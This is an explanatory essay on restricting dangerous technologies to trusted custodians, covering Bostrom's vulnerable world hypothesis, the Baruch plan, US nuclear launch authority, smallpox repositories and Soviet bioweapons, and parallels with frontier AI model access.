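# Trusting "the good guys" with dangerous technology: nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI

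## The case for keeping dangerous technology in trusted hands

Gatekeeping means letting only approved people or organisations have a dangerous capability. It is a middle course between banning a technology for everyone and letting anyone have it. Governments do this with nuclear weapons and the most dangerous pathogens, and in 2026 AI companies and governments began doing it with the strongest AI models. A custodian is the institution that holds such a technology and is responsible for keeping it safe, and may be a state, an army, a laboratory or a company.

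A ban is often unattractive because the technology is dual-use, that is, usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

Nuclear material is dual-use because power stations and bombs rely on the same processes. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further to weapons grade, and a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium.

Laboratories need live pathogens to develop vaccines, test drugs and identify outbreaks. The same pathogens could start an outbreak, and because they multiply, a thief would need very little material.

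An AI model that finds flaws in software helps the owner repair them, but it also helps intruders break in. A model that can assist a virologist can also assist someone who wants to spread a virus. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for gatekeeping has four premises and a conclusion:

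1. Some capabilities let a few people do mass harm.
2. Some people would use them.
3. Defences may come too late.
4. It is easier to secure a few custodians than thousands of holders.
5. Therefore only custodians who deserve trust should have access.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the first two premises at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

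Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. The first physicists to notice might have kept quiet, but others would have worked it out, and before long any inventive science student could have too. Governments could not have removed glass and metal from the world. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

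Very few people need to be destructive for this to happen. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and is beyond deterrence. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as evidence that such people exist. Both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons.

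The more damage a single use of a technology does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from one release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably intercept every plot on their territory, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have the usual wide range of motives. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population,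 or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and claims only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

He also explains why making people less destructive would achieve little. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers helps only if the number needed for catastrophe lies between the old total and the new one, and he suggests this would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The same reasoning counts against weak gatekeeping, because the risk depends on how many would-be destroyers have access. To change that number much, a gatekeeper has to reduce access from millions of people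 to thousands or fewer.

Premise 3, that defences may come too late, is important to the argument because a cheap and timely defence would make gatekeeping unnecessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend the premise for biology and computer security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) A cure takes a long time to develop, and the pathogen keeps copying itself in the meantime. Power grids and water systems often run software with known flaws for years, because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the firm that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the attacker's advantage is smaller for software that is updated often, such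 as web browsers.

Political responses, like medical ones, can be slow. Bostrom observes that protection may be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, yet states may take decades to agree even when the stakes are plain. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2022) notes that after eight years of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. He adds that it may be much harder to destroy a capability after it has spread than to stop it from spreading.

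Premise 4 is partly arithmetic. Suppose each holder of a dangerous item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having it stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is about 0.5 per cent with five holders and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each holder and n is the number of holders. A government can also spend more on guarding each of five sites than on each of 5,000, which lowers p.

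This calculation makes limiting the technology to a few custodians look somewhat safer than it is. Holders who use the same locks and software tend to fail together, and a single large store is a more attractive target. The risk from insiders also depends on how many people, rather than institutions, have authorised access and could steal, misuse or release the technology. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, but Bostrom notes that quite a large number of people within one state may be able to launch them.

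### Four meanings of "trusted"

Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to keep a technology away from most people, but they do not show that any particular custodian should have it. The custodian must also deserve trust, which covers four different things. Someone who leaves a spare key with a neighbour relies on all four.

- Intent: the custodian will not misuse the technology. The neighbour does not let himself in to read the householder's letters.
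- Security: the custodian can stop theft. The neighbour keeps the key in a locked drawer and not under a flowerpot.
- Competence: the custodian can avoid accidents. When the neighbour comes in to water the plants, he remembers to turn off the tap.
- Durability: the custodian will stay that way under new leaders and pressure. The neighbour does not start stealing when he falls into debt, and when he moves out, he does not leave the key for the next tenant.

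Evidence of one kind of trustworthiness is often poor evidence of another. A background check may reveal something about a scientist's intent but almost nothing about how carefully she handles a pipette. A well-guarded laboratory can still belong to a government with bad plans. Durability is the hardest to judge in advance, because it depends on people who have not yet taken charge. Bostrom mentions that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases", the devices used to authorise a launch.

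### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Bostrom recommends gatekeeping only as partial protection. For biology, he suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur experimenters, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These restrictions would help most in the first years after a discovery, when only specialists with particular equipment could exploit it. Those years could be used to prepare more lasting protection. Restricting access fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his story of the glass and the battery.

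According to Bostrom, general protection would take much more. States would need enough surveillance to intercept almost any plot, and global governance would have to be strong enough to bind the states. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the drawbacks. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, its rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. That would be a failure of durability, and there would be no other custodian to take over.

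Hendrycks and colleagues make non-proliferation, their term for gatekeeping, one of three parts of a national strategy for AI. They argue that dual-use technologies should spread widely if they help defenders more than attackers, but that states should restrict those that favour attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They include AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction in the restricted group. They leave open whether to restrict technologies that favour attackers but do only local harm.

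Some proponents would keep dangerous AI systems from terrorists and small pariah states in three ways. States would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Developers would guard model weights against hackers and insiders, and an international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could use functions that anonymous users could not.

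This programme requires less trust than it may seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each great power to hold back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt, so they do not rely on its good intent. They also reject a single government project to monopolise advanced AI, because other states would not accept the holder's word that it meant well and would sabotage the project. They want developers to be able to withstand well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but they think it implausible that a company could keep out the most capable states without driving away the foreign researchers it depends on.

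Trager also argues from self-interest in discussing autonomous weapons. Some powerful states will probably refuse to give these weapons up or to admit the inspectors that a reliable ban would require, which is an argument for authorising a few of them to develop and even stockpile the technology. Their special status would give them a reason to stop others from acquiring it, and security guarantees could reassure the countries that go without. This reasoning supports trust in the authorised states' willingness to police everyone else, but it offers little assurance about what they will do with their own weapons, since a state can be powerful enough to be authorised without being careful.

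AI companies make a different version of the case, arguing that careful developers should work with the most capable models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early and explicit statement of this position, Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need to work with them to gather the evidence. The company admitted that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers with models far behind the most capable ones.

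The case for a careful company building dangerous AI models is strongest if others would build them anyway. If they would not, the company adds to the danger it set out to study. It has also chosen itself for this role, and outsiders cannot verify its intent or competence from a statement of purpose. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to make public commitments and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models and their safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules that would require outside testing and strong security for model weights, and would let the government block a model's release. He wrote that harsher measures may follow if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism in the government's use of the blocking power.

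### Which premise the critics attack

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, disputes premise 1. He doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, and thinks many disputes over the risks of AI and biology stem from disagreement about where the world lies on it.

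Aum Shinrikyo makes premise 2 hard to reject outright, though a sceptic can doubt that people with the motive will often have the skill.

Supporters of open release, who think that wide access to AI strengthens defenders, dispute premise 3. So do people who would put the effort into protective technology, such as the programmer Vitalik Buterin. A critic of premise 4 can object that thieves and spies have fewer places to search if there are only a few large stores.

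Other critics agree that the technology is dangerous but don't trust the people who would control it. Howard Morland, who wrote about the secrets of the hydrogen bomb for the American magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, questioned their intentions, arguing that secrecy in the hands of a few designated experts let the nuclear establishment carry on as before. Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes on government surveillance, warned that even if officials used a system of compulsory cameras lawfully for many years, it would still be there, and hard to dismantle, when worse people took over.

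## How the holders of nuclear weapons and smallpox were chosen, and what restrains them

The people who control nuclear weapons and smallpox were not chosen for their trustworthiness, which gives critics more reason to worry about them. A treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon by a certain date. Two governments hold the smallpox virus because their laboratories were the last to keep it after the disease disappeared. American officials did try once, in 1946, to design a custodian for the atomic bomb from scratch.

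### An international owner for the bomb

Early in 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy for the international control of atomic energy. Acheson sought technical help from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, sat on the board and wrote most of its report. The State Department published it in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

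According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium from which bombs are made. The authority would run the dangerous plants itself and leave the safer ones to nations. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The consultants rejected the more obvious scheme, in which every nation would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would look for cheats. Because nuclear plants are dual-use, an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do next.

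The authority would also do research, because an agency devoted only to enforcement would not have known enough to recognise new threats, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article on the plan. The consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own to fall back on. The plan could therefore work even if some states developed bad intentions, as long as the others found out early.

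President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but changed the part on enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators. Permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto penalties, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide, so that no state could shield itself.

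Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to consolidate America's technological advantage, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. Other nations would first have to open their territory to the authority and hand over their uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs last, once it was satisfied that the controls worked. If the process stalled halfway, the Americans would still have the bomb and the Soviet Union would have lost the means of building one. Even if the process was completed, Soviet scientists would lack the Americans' knowledge of how to make bombs. Most UN members in 1946 sided with Washington, so the veto was the Soviet Union's only dependable protection there.

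Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded within days with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Only the United States had any weapons to destroy at the time, and each government was asking the other to make itself vulnerable first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists Gromyko's proposal last among seven from 1944 to 1946.

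In December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes. A less demanding plan might also have failed, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Soviet scientists tested their first weapon in August 1949.

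### Civilian custody and how it ended

No international body took ownership of the American weapons, so they stayed with the American government, which had to decide who inside it would hold them. The army held them during the war. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, shows that Truman played only a small part in the first attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the order to strike Japan, and the Secretary of War and the army chief of staff approved it. The order allowed commanders to drop further bombs as soon as they had them. Groves later described Truman's role as one of "noninterference".

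The president took control of the bomb's use the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. On 10 August 1945 Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on the memo that it was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". A cabinet member wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible.

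The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 took the whole programme away from the army. It gave research, production and custody of the weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians appointed by the president. The armed forces could have weapons only if the president directed the commission to deliver them. For a few years, then, a general who wanted to start a nuclear war would have needed help from the civilians who held the bombs.

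Military leaders disliked this arrangement, especially after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. The Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, thought atomic war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused. He told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. At a later meeting he said that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it killed women, children and unarmed people. Knight-Boyle adds a practical reason for his caution, which is that the bombs had no locks, so anyone who physically possessed one could set it off.

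In September 1948 the National Security Council put in writing, in NSC-30, that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in war. The rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack, known as "sole authority", began with this document as a restraint on generals.

*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a later White House account, describes how most of the weapons passed from civilian to military custody. In August 1950, weeks after the Korean War began, the government moved some non-nuclear bomb parts to bases in Britain, and it later sent more to ships and bases overseas. On 6 April 1951 Truman authorised a transfer to the military. The commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, regarded this as the end of the commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the commission still held all but a few dozen of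 roughly 1,000 bombs. By the time he left office in 1961, the military controlled 90 per cent of about 18,000.

The military's main argument for holding the weapons itself was speed. Knight-Boyle reports that in the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear bomber command, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it planned on two hours, which was too little time to wait for a civilian agency to unlock its stores. From the 1960s the armed forces fitted weapons with permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a code. These addressed Truman's worry about the lieutenant colonel in a different way from civilian custody, since an officer could now have a bomb without being able to set it off.

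For much of the Cold War, only the president was entitled to order a nuclear attack. But for decades presidents also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the civilian leadership. The last such formal permission that Knight-Boyle found belonged to the commander of North American air defence and lasted until 1992. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors remained technically able to launch until 1997.

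### Five recognised holders and a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, set out which countries would be legally recognised as nuclear powers. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts their civilian nuclear material into bombs. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

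The definition does not depend on a state's conduct. The United States qualified although it had used nuclear weapons on two cities. China, which first tested a device in October 1964, qualified although it was in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution when the cut-off date passed. Good behaviour later could not qualify a state that had missed the date. India tested a device in 1974 and would have had to give up its weapons to join the treaty, however carefully it guarded them. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

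The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date, which leaves less room for argument than a judgment of character. Any standard of responsible behaviour would have needed a judge, and the governments with nuclear weapons would hardly have accepted one. But using a date meant that the five recognised states qualified only by getting the weapons early. Robert Trager's argument that authorised states will help police everyone else fits the treaty fairly well, since all five have an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

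The charge of a double standard starts with Article VI, in which every member, including the five, agrees to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and requires no particular reduction. States without the weapons complain that they gave up something definite for a promise to talk, and that they lost much of their leverage in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely.

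Defenders can point out that the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, when it peaked at around 70,000 warheads. The outlook is now less encouraging. The New START treaty, the last to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

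The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson took the charge further in 1999, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*. He examined how Western journalists and officials explained why some countries could have the bomb and others could not, and found four recurring claims about poorer countries:

- They cannot afford nuclear weapons.
- Deterrence between them would be unstable.
- They lack the technical maturity to look after the weapons.
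- Their governments lack the political maturity to be trusted with them.

Gusterson replied that each worry also applied to the established powers. The United States, too, had poor citizens whom the money spent on weapons could have helped, and it had had its own weapons accidents and false alarms. He called the habit of seeing such defects only in others "nuclear orientalism", after Edward Said's term for the West's picture of an irrational East. He objected to treating the danger as a property of certain nations rather than of the weapons, but he did not recommend that more countries acquire the bomb.

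The doubts Gusterson criticised, about technical and political maturity, are reasonable to have about any custodian, because technical maturity concerns competence and security, and political maturity concerns intent and durability. He shows that Western writers applied these doubts selectively, but not that all holders are equally dangerous. A reader can accept his criticism and still think that each additional nuclear power adds to the risk of war.

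Defenders of the double standard usually say that it worked. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. A government that renounces the bomb wants some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, and the treaty provides this through a common promise and regular checks. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear state.

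It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Many of the countries Kennedy had in mind were allies that the United States had promised to defend, and Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons work. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty in good standing. The treaty probably helped, alongside alliances and threats. Its success does not answer the complaint that it is unfair, which matters in practice because states that consider the bargain broken have less reason to keep their side of it.

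### What happens when a president orders a launch

The treaty lets each holder decide who may use its weapons. In the United States that is still one person, the president, but the reason has changed. Truman wanted control to prevent another nuclear attack. The main argument today is that the president must be able to retaliate before incoming missiles destroy the country's ability to do so.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and Knight-Boyle describe how an order would follow a warning of attack:

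1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to North American air defence, to Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre. Radars can confirm missiles in flight about ten minutes after launch, so that two kinds of sensor support the warning.
2. Officers bring in more and more senior people, and finally the president. In a conference call, military and civilian advisers describe the attack and the possible responses.
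3. The president chooses a response. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase that reportedly includes a book of prepared strike plans. If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command for a new plan.
4. The president proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
5. The command centre sends the order to the launch crews, and Strategic Command carries it out.

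Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that after the other steps the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A president who wanted to attack first could summon the officers himself, without waiting for a warning, and begin at the third step.

The codes establish who is giving the order, but nobody has to agree that the order is wise. The head of Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, may advise the president, who need not listen to them or even include them. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He would help confirm that the order was genuine and make sure the president understood its consequences.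 Neither he nor Congress could overrule it.

Officers must obey legal orders, so they can object to an order only on the ground that it is illegal. The laws of armed conflict require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has stressed that the duty to obey covers only legal orders from a competent authority. But the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

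The prepared plans make it even harder for an officer to refuse an order as illegal. Lawyers help write them, so an order to carry one out already has some legal approval, even though nobody could have judged the president's reasons in advance. An officer who suspected that those reasons were bad would have a few minutes to decide whether to risk his career, and possibly the country's defence, on a legal opinion.

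The codes that identify the president have not always been kept safe. Knight-Boyle repeats reports that Bill Clinton mislaid his for months without anyone noticing. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Anyone who found the codes would still have had to convince an officer that they were the president. The more serious worry is that the real president might be in no condition to decide. Knight-Boyle mentions Richard Nixon's heavy drinking before his resignation and John F. Kennedy's use of strong painkillers.

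Allies have no veto either. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, but the agreement lapsed after the war. When Truman said in November 1950 that his government was considering using the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman expressed only a "desire" to keep him informed. Later agreements went further but still left the decision to the president. Under NATO's 1962 guidelines, for example, allies would be consulted "if time permits".

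Supporters of the present system say that its critics exaggerate the pressure to launch. Some American weapons, particularly those on submarines, would survive an attack, so a president can wait until the facts are clear before retaliating. They add that an enemy who cannot rule out an immediate response is less likely to strike. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that the option to launch at once creates pressure to use it.

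This dispute is about retaliation, where nearly everyone accepts that the president would have no time to consult Congress. American policy has never ruled out a first strike, and a president who orders one can usually choose when. The need for speed is the best reason for leaving the decision to one person, and it is mostly absent in a first strike.

### Attempts to add a second signature

A 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation found that 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Several bills before Congress would restrict that authority, but none would restrict its use in retaliation.

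The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025 would deny federal money to any first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill, as quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, defines a first strike as any nuclear attack made before the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that an enemy has struck the United States or its allies with nuclear weapons. Sirota, a journalist who supports the bill, argues that it would give officers firm legal ground for rejecting an order that Congress had not approved. They would need to check only whether Congress had voted, rather than make a difficult judgment about proportionality.

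The less demanding Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, the act's sponsor, the Democratic congressman Scott Peters, accepts as valid both the complaint that the bill restricts a president too much in a crisis and the complaint that its exception for launching on warning of an attack weakens it too much. The bill is also weak because the president appoints the Secretary of Defense and can dismiss him. The certification requirement may delay a rash order, but is unlikely to stop a determined president for long.

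Other bills would declare that the United States will never use nuclear weapons first, or would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out an order to use them without a declaration of war. All of them raise a constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service regards the president's authority to order a nuclear strike as inherent in the role of commander in chief. *First Use Nuclear Strike Amendment 2025* (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025) argues that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution, because the power to declare war belongs to Congress.

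The war with Iran has turned the debate towards whether Donald Trump might use nuclear weapons against that country. In May 2026 *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the political scientist Rose McDermott, argued that Trump showed many of the traits that can lead a leader to use nuclear weapons unwisely, and called on legislators and senior officials to act. A month earlier Representative Gabe Vasquez had backed Peters's bill with the war in mind (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War*, 2026). By 1 November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, 2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly in 2025 that "we just can't ever use them",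 but nothing in American law would hold him to that.

Dumbacher thinks the bills are unlikely to advance, because few members of Congress have signed on. She also says narrowing the purpose of American nuclear weapons could lead some allies to build their own. Allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its weapons against an enemy who does them extreme harm, and they might lose confidence in that promise.

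Sole authority is common among nuclear states, but some require more than one person to make the decision (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In Pakistan the decision formally belongs to a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, and in India to a council under the prime minister. The French president and the British prime minister decide alone. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs the other two to order a launch. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers the command system.

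A committee that must approve a nuclear launch can be a weak restraint, because its members may owe their positions to the leader or be out of reach in a crisis. No nuclear state has ever tested its procedure with a real order. Still, requiring a second person's agreement forces the leader to explain himself to somebody, which the American procedure does not do.

### Smallpox, two repositories and a secret weapon

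With smallpox, governments tried to reduce the number of custodians, and officially they succeeded. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). It is the only human disease people have eradicated. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease extinct in 1980. From then on, the only known sources of infection were samples in laboratory freezers.

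In the mid-1970s more than seventy laboratories reported holding smallpox virus. WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to one of a few approved centres. A fatal infection that began at a medical school in Birmingham, England, in 1978 made the request more urgent. Britain sent its collection to the United States, and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983. That left two official repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a virus institute in Moscow.

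WHO had no power to search for samples, so the reduction depended on what governments and laboratories reported. WHO could not find a stock that a government meant to hide, or vials that everyone had forgotten. American laboratories have since found several such forgotten vials.

The Soviet Union seemed a natural choice to hold smallpox virus because a Soviet health official had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and Soviet factories had supplied it with large amounts of vaccine. But the Soviet army was producing smallpox as a weapon at a closed military institute in Zagorsk, north-east of Moscow. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no means of verifying compliance. Soviet leaders soon expanded the weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

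Eradicating smallpox made the virus more valuable as a weapon. As governments stopped vaccinating, each new generation grew up without immunity. A state that had kept the virus for weapons could then attack people who were vulnerable partly because its own health officials had helped to eradicate the disease.

Western governments learned the extent of the programme from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the network was a front for military work. Ken Alibek, the network's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that the army kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox at Zagorsk and replaced it as it lost potency. He also described work on a production line at Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia.

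Alibek is the main source for the tonnages, and other specialists have questioned some of his claims about genetically modified viruses. But the Russian government admitted that a large illegal programme had existed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the offensive work had continued after the Soviet Union joined the convention, and issued a decree to end it. He also conceded that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk. That September, Russia confirmed in a joint statement with Britain and the United States that it had ended the programme.

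Russia has never published a full account of the smallpox work, and its military laboratories stayed closed to foreign visitors. In 1994 it moved the official stock from Moscow to Vector, the institute that Alibek had linked to the weapon, and WHO later approved the new site. Vector's head now represents the institute on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, alongside a scientist from the CDC. Since 2021 the US State Department has assessed that Russia again has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

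As a custodian of smallpox, the Soviet Union might have passed an inspection of its security and competence while failing on intent. WHO inspectors could have found every vial in the Moscow repository in order and still learned nothing about Zagorsk.

### Whether to destroy the last stocks

The two repositories were meant to be temporary. WHO first planned to destroy their contents in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries wanted time for research. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, scheduled the destruction for 1999. In 1999 the Assembly allowed the two governments to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). The research was still unfinished in 2002, so the Assembly granted another extension in *Smallpox eradication* (2002), which it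 called "temporary" but for which it set no end date.

Supporters of keeping the virus say medical research still needs it, particularly since there are no patients to test new treatments on. Smallpox might return from a hidden stock, a forgotten freezer or a laboratory that builds the virus. WHO reported in 2019 that synthetic biology had made it possible to create the virus from public information with common laboratory procedures.

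Those who want the smallpox virus destroyed say that the essential research is largely complete. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, which the campaigning group delivered to WHO with two others, cited a 2011 review that had found the research programme close to its end. The campaigners complained that the number of projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero. They can also argue that as long as the virus exists, somebody may steal it or let it escape.

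Synthetic biology supports arguments both for keeping the two collections of smallpox virus and for destroying them. If anyone with enough skill can rebuild the virus, destroying the collections will not remove the threat, and defenders may want the real virus to test their drugs. But scientists could also rebuild it if they needed it, so there is less reason to store it for testing. Destroying the collections would still remove one route to an outbreak and end a privilege that only two states have.

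The two states that hold the smallpox virus have been the strongest supporters of keeping it. Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper, reported a stormy WHO discussion in which Washington and Moscow argued for preservation while other countries wanted the samples destroyed. The other governments could outvote them in the World Health Assembly but could not enter the laboratories in Atlanta and Siberia to destroy the samples themselves.

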